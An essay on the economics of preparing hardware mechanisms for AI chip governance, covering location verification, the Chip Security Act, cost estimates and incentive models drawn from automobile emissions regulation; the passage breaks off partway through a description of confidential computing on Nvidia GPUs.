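# Who pays for preparing AI chip governance before any mandate exists

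## What is being prepared, and what each stage costs

AI chip governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence through the processors that train and run it. Its proponents want features in or around those processors that let an outside party check where a chip is, what kind of computation it has performed or whether anyone has tampered with it. Some proposals would also stop a chip from working without permission. Most of the discussion concerns two uses. The first is enforcing US restrictions on exports of the country's most capable AI chips to China, which smugglers get around. The second is verifying any future agreement between companies or states to limit AI development, since each party will want evidence that the others are complying.

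A hardware-enabled mechanism is a governance feature built into a chip, its firmware (the low-level software supplied by the maker) or its enclosure. A governed chip is an AI chip with at least one working mechanism of this kind. As of early December 2026, no US law requires anyone to make governed chips, though Congress is close to passing a bill that would require companies to keep track of the chips they export. Preparing a mechanism takes years of research, prototyping, attack testing, chip design and standards work. Someone has to pay for this work before a mandate, meaning a legal duty to have the mechanism in place, gives anyone a reason to buy the result. The cost depends mostly on how far development must go, and taking a mechanism all the way to production can cost more than a hundred times as much as stopping early.

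### AI chips and the firms behind them

A neural network's arithmetic is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these operations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. The H100, a data-centre GPU from the American company Nvidia, has 80 billion transistors, and a leading AI developer may use more than 100,000 H100s to train a model. Nvidia has since released faster generations, including Blackwell.

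Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines from ASML in the Netherlands and a few other suppliers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, attribute much of the appeal of governing AI through hardware to this concentration. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that come from very few sources. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them need not affect much of the rest of the electronics industry.

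The split between chip design and manufacture affects who pays. TSMC makes what the designer sends, so anything that has to be built into the silicon is up to Nvidia or one of the few other firms that design AI accelerators, such as AMD and Google. An outside laboratory can study a finished chip, sometimes work with its firmware, and build things around it, but it cannot add a circuit to the chip.

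### The mechanisms

Location verification lets a chip prove roughly where it is, usually by how fast it answers signals from servers at known places. Offline licensing lets a chip run only while it holds a valid, unexpired cryptographic licence, which the chip checks without an outside connection. Workload attestation produces a signed statement about a computation, such as how much computing power or what data a training run used. An auditor can check the statement without seeing the model. O'Gara and colleagues add a related mechanism, cluster configuration verification, in which encrypted links between chips would reveal, and could limit, how many of them work together.

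All of these fail if the owner can open the chip and rewire it or read out its secrets, so most designs also call for a tamper-resistant enclosure, which makes intrusion difficult or leaves traces of it. The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines several of these functions. It puts a secure processor next to the AI chip inside such an enclosure. The processor monitors the instructions and data going in and out and enforces rules that its overseers can update later, so nobody has to know today which rules will be needed. However, all traffic to and from the chip must pass through the extra processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, describes the effect on performance as an open question.

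Ansari describes three ways to meter a chip, meaning to count the operations it performs, and their costs differ widely. The cheap way is to reuse the performance counters already in an H100, which track operations, memory traffic and power. Nvidia included them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so a determined owner could probably falsify them. A costlier way is to scatter small security blocks across the chip, each of which counts down an allowance and gates a piece of essential logic. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or half a percent of an H100. This takes little silicon, but it has to be in the design before the chip is manufactured. The third option, FlexHEG, has a single boundary to defend, which makes it easier to harden physically but also leaves it exposed to a single successful break.

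### Five stages and their prices

The road from proposal to working product has five stages:

1. Paper design. Researchers specify what the mechanism does, what evidence it yields and which attackers it must withstand.
2. Prototype. Engineers get it running on chips that already exist, by changing firmware or by retrofitting hardware around the chip.
3. Red-teaming. Skilled people, for pay, try to break it before anyone relies on it.
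4. Integration. A chip designer builds the mechanism into a new chip, up to tape-out, the point at which the finished design goes to the factory. After tape-out, any change to the silicon needs a new design cycle.
5. Volume production and upkeep. Factories turn out governed chips in quantity, and somebody keeps the keys, servers, updates and inspections going for as long as the chips are in use.

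Few figures have been published for these stages, and nearly all are estimates rather than accounts of money spent. Paper design is the cheapest stage, and its cost is almost entirely salaries. Much of the existing work has come from universities and non-profit institutes. O'Gara and colleagues' study, for example, grew out of a single workshop in August 2024. A serious design effort of one or two years would probably cost between a few hundred thousand and a couple of million dollars, but this is a guess based on the price of researchers' time.

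Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants, estimates that the next step would require $2 million to $10 million over two to three years for an organisation developing flexHEG. If a hardware security engineer costs $300,000 a year with equipment and overheads, the low end would pay for about three people for two years, and the high end for about eleven people for three. Teams of that size can write a detailed design and build a demonstrator, but the estimate would not cover producing a competitive AI chip.

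Red-teaming has no settled price, partly because there is no agreed standard for what the hardware must withstand. Ansari distinguishes between commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with seals and inspections, rather than to be unbreakable. O'Gara and colleagues set a higher standard and want protection against physical attack by well-resourced opponents, "potentially up to and including state-level actors". The choice of standard changes the budget a good deal, because testing against a state-level opponent requires laboratory equipment and rare specialists, and a product that fails must be redesigned and retested. Ansari's lower standard seems adequate where inspectors can check the seal, but it does much less for a chip that has already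 disappeared into a country that admits no inspectors.

Costs rise sharply at the integration stage. The usual reference point is a set of estimates from about 2018 by the consultancy International Business Strategies, which put the cost of designing a 5-nanometre chip, roughly the H100's generation, at around $540 million, and a much older 65-nanometre chip at under $30 million. These are industry averages that include software and validation, and actual projects may cost far more or less. The 5-nanometre figure is 54 to 270 times what Longview had in mind for a flexHEG organisation, so even a large error would leave a wide gap.

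Only part of the $540 million should be charged to governance, because Nvidia will design its next chip anyway. A governance mechanism adds the engineering needed to fit it in, a little silicon, more verification work and some risk of delay, and nobody outside the chip companies is in a good position to estimate what those cost. A chipmaker that adds a mechanism to a planned product spends a modest and mostly undisclosed share of its existing budget, while anyone else would have to pay for a whole chip. Outside funders can therefore do little at this stage except persuade the chipmaker.

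Time is a harder constraint than money here. Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms fully, and that it would take another 4 years for governed chips to become widespread enough to matter, because older chips keep working after the new ones arrive. The total is five and a half to eight years from a decision to start. Later work has borrowed this range from one group's judgement, so its repetition should not count as confirmation. Ansari's own ratings also suggest a long wait. They place on-chip metering third on a four-step scale (currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, speculative) because it has no working prototype. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature.

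Upkeep is the easiest stage to overlook because it begins after development is finished. Somebody has to manage each governed chip's keys, patch its firmware and follow up when it stops responding. These costs recur every year and grow with the number of chips, so a one-off grant is a poor way to fund them.

### Location verification as a worked example

Location verification is further along in preparation than any of the more ambitious mechanisms, and it got there without going through the most expensive stage.

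On paper the method is simple. A landmark server, standing at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that only it holds and sends it back. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip took *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. An answer within 2 milliseconds places it inside a circle of 300 kilometres. (Light in optical fibre is a third slower, so the true distance is usually smaller still.)

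Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore, and a smuggler takes it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. If a landmark in Singapore sends the chip a challenge, the reply can't arrive in less than about 17 milliseconds, whatever the smuggler does to the network. An owner can add delay to make a chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look nearer. Unpredictable delays also make the check less precise for honest owners. If signing adds an unpredictable 5 milliseconds, the radius of the circle where the chip could be grows by 750 kilometres, and a law-abiding owner with a slow connection may fail a check that he ought to pass.

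Developers have taken the ping-based method as far as a prototype on Nvidia H100s. The prototype needed no new silicon because each H100 already carries a private key, which Nvidia builds in so that customers can confirm the chip is genuine. But the check depends on that key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracts it can have a cheap computer in Singapore answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. It also depends on the firmware signing only what it should, and on the landmark servers being where their operator claims and being run honestly. The H100 has no network connection of its own, so every message passes through the surrounding computer, which belongs to the person under suspicion. The signature and the speed of light protect the result from tampering by that computer, but nothing compels the owner to let the messages through.

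A demonstration on a few H100s shows whether existing chips can answer a ping with a signature. Red-teaming is needed to find out how long the key would stay secret in a laboratory whose staff are trying to extract it. The demonstration also leaves open how many false alarms hundreds of thousands of chips would raise in a year, and what a regulator should do when a chip stops responding. The chip may have been smuggled, a cable may be broken, or the customer may have good reasons for keeping the machine off the internet.

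These gaps explain much of the tone of *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Tracking AI Chips* compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and favours a centralised ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. Pings would probably be cheaper than inspections alone and scale better as the number of chips grows. The study puts the system's cost at "feasible but non-trivial". The system would probably make smuggling more expensive and produce leads for investigators, though people would still have to check those leads in person. The study also warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

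Their recommendations also show who would do the upkeep. One body should know where each chip belongs and report when it is elsewhere, even after the chip has changed hands several times. A third party, certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls), should run the landmark and reporting servers, so that no company checks itself. Neither job requires a new chip, but both require staff and servers for years, and a ping-based system will stop working if no one pays to run it.

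So location verification can go from prototype through red-teaming to wide use without being integrated into new chips. A version with stronger protection for the key might well need a new chip, but American lawmakers have had in mind the version achievable now, which doesn't need one.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as H.R. 3447 in the House and S. 1705 in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered AI chip sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. The industry disputed whether this was possible, but Nvidia privately told a sponsor of the bill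 that it was, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The term "chip security mechanism" is wider than it sounds. A fuller draft, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered to the annual defence bill in June, has a menu of four:

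- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another body that the Secretary judges reliable, on condition that American companies giving them keep continuous and secure control of the chips;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
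- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Only the ping-based option clearly requires a hardware-enabled mechanism. An American cloud company with data centres abroad could comply with signed statements, if the Secretary agreed, and another exporter could comply with site visits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who can predict a visit can move the evidence. The objection is right about the definition, but the June draft would not prevent the Secretary from requiring surprise visits in the regulations.

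The requirement that the Secretary use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" does more than the menu to determine what the mandate could contain. The first rule can draw on whatever researchers and companies have ready by the day the President signs, but anything they finish a year later has to wait. The committee's March version paired this requirement with the words "to the maximum extent practicable". In the June amendment, the duty applies only so far as it is consistent with recommendations that the Secretary makes to Congress within 210 days of enactment, after assessing costs and feasibility. That change gives the Commerce Department considerable control over how demanding its own mandate will be.

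Under other clauses of the June draft, the first rule need not require new hardware. The draft does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or any mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning, or to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. It does not forbid the Secretary to do these things under some other power. The duties fall on companies that design chips, not on those that only fabricate them, so TSMC is largely exempt. Chips inside the United States are also exempt, as are chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. The Secretary may waive requirements that unduly burden American competitiveness, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative case, and conclude that other export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rule.

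The draft makes more demanding mechanisms a subject for study. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three years, the Secretary would assess which enhancements, including ways to prevent tampering, could make tracking more reliable. The assessment would also cover what they would cost, how they would affect performance and how expensive it would be to defeat them at scale. If some prove suitable, the Secretary may require them, no later than two years after completing the assessment. The draft would also require the department to identify and support research where that would speed progress, and to develop incentives for industry, but it appropriates no money for either. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee version would cost the federal government $12 million over 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.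 The $12 million excludes industry's own costs and is about the same as the upper end of Longview's range for one flexHEG organisation.

### Where the law stands

The Chip Security Act has been included in the defence authorization, an annual bill that Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include it. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), this text includes the Act along with two other export-control bills, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include them. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US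 House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote within the week and that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

As of 9 December 2026, the Act was in the House's final text but was not yet law. Passage looked likely but not certain, because a year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a comparable measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. The details may also differ from the June draft, since negotiators had more than five months to change it.

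No hardware-enabled mechanism is mandatory today. If the Act passes in the form Huizenga offered, exporters will have to show that their chips have not been diverted, probably by the end of 2027. Ping-based location verification will be one of several accepted ways to do this. Offline licensing, workload attestation, on-chip metering, tamper-resistant enclosures and flexHEG will still not be required. The tamper-resistance work comes closest to being required, because the later assessments must cover it.

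If enactment came in December 2026, the first assessment of enhancements would be due by December 2028, and a requirement based on it could follow as late as December 2030. A chipmaker that waited for the assessment before starting on a new mechanism would, by Aarne and colleagues' estimate, have it ready between mid-2030 and the end of 2032, and governed chips would be widespread only between 2034 and 2036. Starting at the end of 2026 would bring those dates forward by two years, but during those two years the chipmaker would be paying for a feature that no law requires and that the Commerce Department might, after studying it, decide not to require.

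## Why a chipmaker has little reason to pay first

Companies that design AI chips are in the best position to prepare governance mechanisms. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Washington think tank CNAS expects them to do the large majority of the research and development, since the mechanisms have to work inside products they sell. The early stages would cost a large chipmaker very little. But others can use much of what early work produces without paying for it, and a chipmaker that gets a mechanism working makes it easier for a government to require one. The increased chance of a mandate is probably the more serious obstacle, because a grant does not remove it.

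### What others can use without paying

The modern theory of public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, goes back to Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Society should keep spending on such a good until the last dollar brings its users a total of one dollar in benefit. A buyer acting alone stops much earlier, when another dollar would bring him less than a dollar of benefit. Asking each user to contribute what the good is worth to him doesn't solve this, because he does better by understating its worth and letting the others pay. Economists now usually add to the definition that nobody can exclude those who don't pay.

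Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) argues that firms underinvest in research because the results are uncertain, reusing them costs almost nothing, and the inventor captures only part of their value. Information is also hard to sell because buyers can't judge it until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to buy it. A red-teaming laboratory that finds a way to extract the signing key from a GPU will struggle to sell the finding to other chipmakers, because an explanation good enough to convince them would reveal much of what they would be paying for.

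Several outputs of preparation closely fit Samuelson's description of a public good. Any chipmaker can build on a published design for a location check. Knowing that an attack defeats a particular enclosure is as useful to AMD as to Nvidia. A technical standard is worth little unless everyone may follow it, because a landmark server must be able to query chips from every maker. The knowledge that a mechanism works is also a public good, and it is the one regulators care about most.

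A firm can keep other outputs to itself. Patents are an intermediate case. Anyone may read one, and any number of engineers could use the idea at once, but the law lets the owner exclude or charge them for about twenty years. Integration know-how is easier to guard because it consists of confidential design files, test suites and the experience of engineers who have fitted a security block into a chip without delaying its launch. Rivals acquire it slowly, mostly by hiring those engineers. CNAS divides the work along similar lines. It suggests that academic and commercial laboratories could develop tamper-proof enclosures, and that NIST, the US standards agency, should produce standards and reference designs for the whole industry, while chipmakers handle what has to go into their own products.

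The public-good argument applies best to paper design, red-teaming and standards. It applies much less to integration, where most of the money goes, because AMD can't free-ride on a circuit inside Nvidia's chip. If Nvidia hesitates to add the circuit, a more likely reason is that its customers wouldn't pay extra for it, since most of the benefit goes to people who neither make nor buy the chip, such as export-control officers or a foreign government that wants evidence of compliance. Carmakers once faced the same problem with clean exhaust. Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars and concluded that the government had to shape the market.

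### When preparing pays

Suppose a chipmaker is deciding whether to develop a mechanism before any law requires it. Five quantities matter:

- K is the cost of preparation.
- B is the advantage of being ready if a mandate comes, such as sales won from rivals who are still redesigning their chips.
- L is the profit that a mandate costs the firm, before counting B.
- q0 is the chance of a mandate if the firm does not prepare.
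- q1 is the chance of a mandate if it does.

A firm that waits expects to lose q0·L. A firm that prepares pays K for certain and then, with probability q1, loses L and gains B. Preparing is the better choice when

q1·B − (q1 − q0)·L > K.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that K is $50 million, B is $400 million, L is $2 billion and q0 is 20%. If preparation leaves the chance of a mandate at 20%, the firm expects to gain $80 million from being ready and spends $50 million, so it comes out $30 million ahead and prepares. If preparation raises the chance to 25%, the expected gain from being ready grows to $100 million, but the added risk of a mandate has an expected cost of $100 million. That leaves the firm $50 million behind after the cost of preparing, so it does not prepare. The break-even point is just under 22%, so an increase of two percentage points is enough to deter the firm.

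At 25%, the firm would gain nothing by preparing even if somebody else paid the whole $50 million. At 30%, it would turn the money down. A subsidy can cancel K, but a firm in this position is mainly worried about L. Nobody outside the chip companies knows how large L is for a given mechanism. L may be close to zero for a location check that runs in firmware, but very large for offline licensing if foreign customers don't want chips a government can switch off.

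The Chip Security Act would make the gap between q0 and q1 depend directly on preparation, because its first rule could require only techniques that are already feasible when the Act becomes law. A chipmaker with a working tamper-resistant module in its laboratory therefore adds to what the Commerce Department could require. Preparation would also affect the department's later assessments of stronger mechanisms, because the department would have to judge their cost and effect on performance, and chipmakers have the best evidence on both.

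A mandate becomes more likely only if officials find out what the chipmaker can do, so the firm has some reason to prepare quietly or to play down its results. Firms don't always act on that incentive, as Nvidia's private assurance to a sponsor of the bill shows.

The calculation changes if outsiders do the work. Suppose a university builds the prototype, and the chance of a mandate becomes 25% whatever the chipmaker does. Holding back no longer makes a mandate less likely, so q0 and q1 are equal, and the firm gains an expected $50 million by preparing. But the university's work still leaves the firm worse off. Its best option used to be to wait, with an expected loss of $400 million, and is now to prepare, with an expected loss of $450 million. It would therefore have paid up to $50 million to stop the prototype. Outside preparation gives a chipmaker a reason to get ready, but also a reason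 to lobby against whoever is paying for the outside work.

If a mandate has a 90% chance of passing and the firm can't affect that chance, the same figures give a gain of $310 million from being ready. Location verification is already close to this situation, because it has a working prototype and a bill that is likely to pass. The incentive problem is much worse for mechanisms that no outsider can finish and no bill yet requires, such as on-chip metering and flexHEG.

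### Smog control and the carmakers

American carmakers had to decide in the 1950s and 1960s how hard to work on pollution controls that no national law yet required. On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing such controls. Fifteen states made the fullest public version of the charge the next year, in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the companies had:

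- cross-licensed their pollution-control patents from July 1955, and agreed that if one of them obtained a licence from an outsider, the others would get equally good terms;
- agreed to install new equipment only on a uniform date;
- agreed in 1961 to keep a crankcase device off cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year, although they could have fitted it for 1962 and some of them were willing to;
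- agreed to restrict publicity about their research.

The device cost the buyer only $5 to $10, according to TIME's January 1969 report on the federal suit. The government also alleged that car executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models, and that they fitted the controls only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

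If the charges were true, sharing patents and fixing a common date removed B, the advantage of being first, and restricting publicity kept q1 close to q0 by keeping regulators from learning what was possible. The alleged episode with the 1966 models resembles the university prototype case because, once outsiders had shown that the controls worked, the carmakers could no longer delay the requirement by holding back.

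No court ever found that the allegations were true. A grand jury sat for eighteen months without returning an indictment, and the companies settled without admitting anything. When the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), it described the government's case as resting on "a novel and unadjudicated theory" and noted that well-informed people disagreed about who would have won. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed the decision. According to ELR's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), a court later dismissed the consolidated suits that 22 states and others had brought over the same alleged conspiracy. The cross-licence did exist. The district court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the settlement, names it and requires the companies to license the patents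 it had covered to anyone, free of royalties. But a cross-licence can also be an honest way to spread a useful device, and Chrysler said that the suit would discourage the joint work that the government claimed to want.

There is somewhat better evidence that carmakers would not have acted on their own. Equitable Growth (2016), in a history of automotive emissions control, judges it unlikely that they would have begun addressing emissions without regulation. A report for the California Air Resources Board observes that carmakers typically oppose exhaust standards as costly or technically infeasible, and that in most cases regulators phased the rules in gradually or the effect on vehicle costs proved modest. One would expect this view from a regulator's report, but the two periods it covers were chosen because standards tightened most sharply then. An official who hears from a chipmaker that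 a mechanism is infeasible should probably give the claim less weight but not ignore it.

### Models of holding back and moving first

The car cases prompted economists to model the problem. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, treated the industry as a single decision-maker facing a regulator that can't commit to a standard in advance. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarises the result: if the regulator doesn't know how much the industry could achieve, the industry invests too little in order to get a weaker standard. In the model in Gersbach and Glazer (1999), *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, firms refuse to invest at all and the regulator has to drop the rule. They found that an emissions tax may not solve this, but tradeable permits can, even if no firm ends up trading any. The equivalent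 for chips would be a limited stock of permits to export chips without the mechanism, which firms that had prepared could sell to firms that hadn't. A security agency seems very unlikely to let exporters buy such exemptions.

Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, worked out how much a firm does early if it thinks the government may relent. Let P be the chance of relief. The cost of improving the product rises with the square of the improvement, at rate a for early work and at rate b for work done at the last minute. In the final round of Kleit's game, the firm does this fraction of the early work that would be best for society:

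(1 − P)(a + b) / (a + (1 − P)b)

If b is twice a, a 50% chance of relief reduces early work by only a quarter, an 80% chance reduces it by 57%, and certainty reduces it to nothing. Doubt about enforcement therefore reduces early work much less than confidence that the government will give way. Carmakers had reason for some confidence on fuel economy. They asked for relief from the standards in 1984 and 1985 and got it as the model years were beginning, when they could have complied only by restricting the mix of cars they sold. Chipmakers have a reason to make similar requests, because the Commerce Secretary can waive chip requirements for the sake of American competitiveness. Kleit also points out that the simplest theory, in which firms never invest and governments always relent, doesn't match the history. Carmakers complained about emissions standards and won delays, but they did install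 the controls.

Puller's contribution was to add competitors. In his model the regulator announces a standard, firms spend on reducing the cost of meeting it, the regulator reviews their progress and changes the standard, and the firms then compete for customers. Innovation pays a firm by lowering its own cost of compliance and, if it leads to a stricter standard, by raising its rivals' costs. Against this, the stricter standard raises the firm's own costs as well (economists call this the ratchet effect), some of the know-how leaks to rivals, and the research itself costs money. Puller solved the model numerically for one set of assumed parameters:

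| Market | Can the regulator commit? | Innovation | Share of pollution per unit removed | Share of the possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 0.12 | 90% | 98% |
| One firm | No | 0.00 | 77% | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 0.10 | 98% | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 0.08 | 97% | 99% |

A monopolist does no research if the regulator can't commit to a standard. Two competing firms do nearly as much as they would under a fixed standard, because if one holds back, the other can move ahead and trigger a stricter rule that the first would have to meet.

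But this competitive pressure depends on the innovator being able to keep its discovery and on the regulator being willing to tighten the standard even if that hurts a competitor. In Puller's two-firm example, innovation falls from 0.08 to 0.04 when 40% of each firm's technology leaks to the other, and to zero when 80% does. If the second firm's compliance costs are only a little higher than the first's, the regulator eases the standard to keep the market competitive, and the first firm has almost no reason to do extra research. If they are much higher, the first firm innovates heavily and drives its rival out. If they are higher still, the regulator gives up on regulating. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the functional forms and parameters he chose, so the direction of each effect is more informative than the exact numbers.

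Some firms have moved first. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and then supported international limits on CFCs while smaller producers were far behind. The oil company Unocal researched cleaner petrol in the late 1980s and showed California's air regulator in 1991 that certain changes were cheap. Unocal did not mention its patent applications, and the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with them. Courts later awarded Unocal 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners who infringed.

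In the investment condition, such a firm's B is larger than its L, so it wants a mandate. Suppose a smaller chip designer would lose only $200 million from a mandate and the other illustrative figures stay the same. It gains $30 million by preparing if the chance of a mandate stays at 20%, and $40 million if its work raises the chance to 25%. The most likely candidates are challengers with few foreign sales to lose and a good security team. In Nvidia's case, an American mandate might raise AMD's costs but would not affect those of Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which might gain customers who dislike governed chips.

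### Reasons to prepare anyway

Customers who want security pay for part of the work regardless of any mandate. According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already contain many of the features needed for governance, because customers want to run only approved software or to keep code and data private. If selling these features is worth R to the firm with or without a mandate, the left side of the condition becomes R + q1·B − (q1 − q0)·L. In the example with a 25% chance of a mandate, the firm prepares once R exceeds $50 million.

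Commercial chip security only partly overlaps with what governance needs. Most of it protects a chip's owner from other people, but governance security has to withstand the owner, who has physical possession of the chip and can spend years trying to break it. CNAS notes that designers don't typically build commercial security features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. Confidential computing in the cloud comes closest to meeting this need, because the customer who rents a chip wants protection from the company that houses it.

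Experience in other industries suggests that commercial demand for security is lower than governments want. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) covers seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set them up believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Their view fits what one would expect of chips, though it is an opinion rather than a measurement, and the study is about AI developers.

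A chipmaker might also want some mechanisms for its own purposes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that customers have bought Nvidia's cheaper gaming GPUs in bulk and linked them together for AI training, in breach of its terms of service. A feature that revealed or limited such clusters would help Nvidia keep charging more for data-centre chips. This gives it a reason to develop cluster verification, but little reason to develop the other mechanisms.

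A chipmaker might also pay early to influence the rule itself. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) models the conditions under which companies seek stricter standards on their own products, and finds that they can get them by choosing what scientific information to give the regulator. A chipmaker with a working mechanism could likewise steer the Commerce Department towards a design that suits its own architecture. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that chipmakers should prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones, but calls getting them to take part before a mandate "the hard part". Easier exports could be another incentive, since L would shrink, and might even become a gain, if governed chips could be sold in markets that are otherwise closed.

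The expectation of a rule can also be a strong incentive. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power-station exhaust and found that regulation and the anticipation of it stimulated invention more than public research spending did. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that a credible threat that is not certain to be carried out can be the best policy for encouraging cleaner technology.

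These findings are the best evidence against paying for preparation with public money, since they suggest that a firm promise to regulate would get more done. They carry over to AI chips only in part, because much of the sulphur equipment came from specialist suppliers, who sold to power companies and sell more when a rule arrives. A supplier like that faces no L. A company making tamper-resistant enclosures for AI chips would be in the same position, except that it would need a chipmaker to design the enclosure into its product.

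### One dominant supplier

Gomes describes the frontier chip industry as "essentially Nvidia in design and TSMC in fabrication". This concentration weakens part of the public-good argument. Suppose, again for illustration, that a shared standard costs $50 million and is worth $60 million to chipmakers as a group. If four firms divide the market equally, each gets $15 million of benefit and none will pay for the standard alone. If one firm has 90% of the market, it gets $54 million and can profitably pay for the whole standard, even if the others use it for free. Free-riding among chipmakers is therefore a poor explanation for a lack of spending by Nvidia. The public-good argument still applies to the benefits for export-control officers and the wider public, because no chipmaker collects those, however large its market share.

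The prospect of regulation discourages a dominant firm even more. A firm with no serious rival can't gain by raising rivals' costs, and if it keeps quiet about what is possible, no one else will show the regulator. A monopolist also gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, as Arrow's 1962 paper showed, because part of what it earns only replaces profit it already had. A governed chip would mostly replace sales of an ungoverned one. Nvidia is not a pure monopolist, since AMD sells competing chips and Google designs its own, so it falls somewhere between the one-firm and two-firm cases in Puller's model. Its exact position depends on whether a competitor could get a mechanism to market soon enough for Congress to notice.

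Antitrust law also treats the two situations differently. Four carmakers would have needed an agreement to hold back, because any one of them could gain by moving first, and the Justice Department could sue over the agreement. A dominant chipmaker can decide alone to spend its money on something else, and antitrust law will seldom restrict that choice. The law does leave chipmakers room to share the cost of standards or attack testing. The District Court's 1982 judgment barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay devices but expressly allowed lawful joint research. Puller thinks such ventures are fairly safe as long as members may also do their own research, since each then remains free to move ahead of the others.

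Puller suggests that in industries with a single supplier, the temptation to suppress innovation may justify paying for "public interest" research. The prototype would then belong to someone who has no reason to fear a mandate. Selling such work can be difficult for an outside company. W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry both developed exhaust controls to reduce smog, but according to TIME, Detroit's carmakers rejected their systems and adopted two of their own. An outside developer of chip mechanisms could likewise change what the government can require and then sell nothing. That makes the work a poor investment and leaves it to funders who don't need a return.

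## What companies have paid for without being told to

Companies have already paid for much of what a governed chip would need, usually because customers wanted it for reasons unrelated to governance. More recently, Nvidia has paid for location software while under heavy political pressure, and a few smaller firms have invested in products that would sell much better if Congress passed a mandate.

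### Security that customers already buy

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. Its buyers are mostly organisations that rent computers they don't control. A hospital that runs a model on patient records in somebody else's data centre can encrypt the records in storage and in transit, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them before it can compute, and at that point the data centre's staff could read them. Nvidia brought the feature to its GPUs with the H100. It works roughly like this:

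1. The customer's program runs in a protected area of the server's main processor, which comes from AMD or Intel. The data centre's own software can't read that area.
2. The GPU produces a report on its firmware and settings and signs it with its built-in private key.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the report with the values Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware.
4. If they match, the customer releases the data, which travels between processor and GPU only in encrypted form. The GPU stops the rest of the server from reading its memory.

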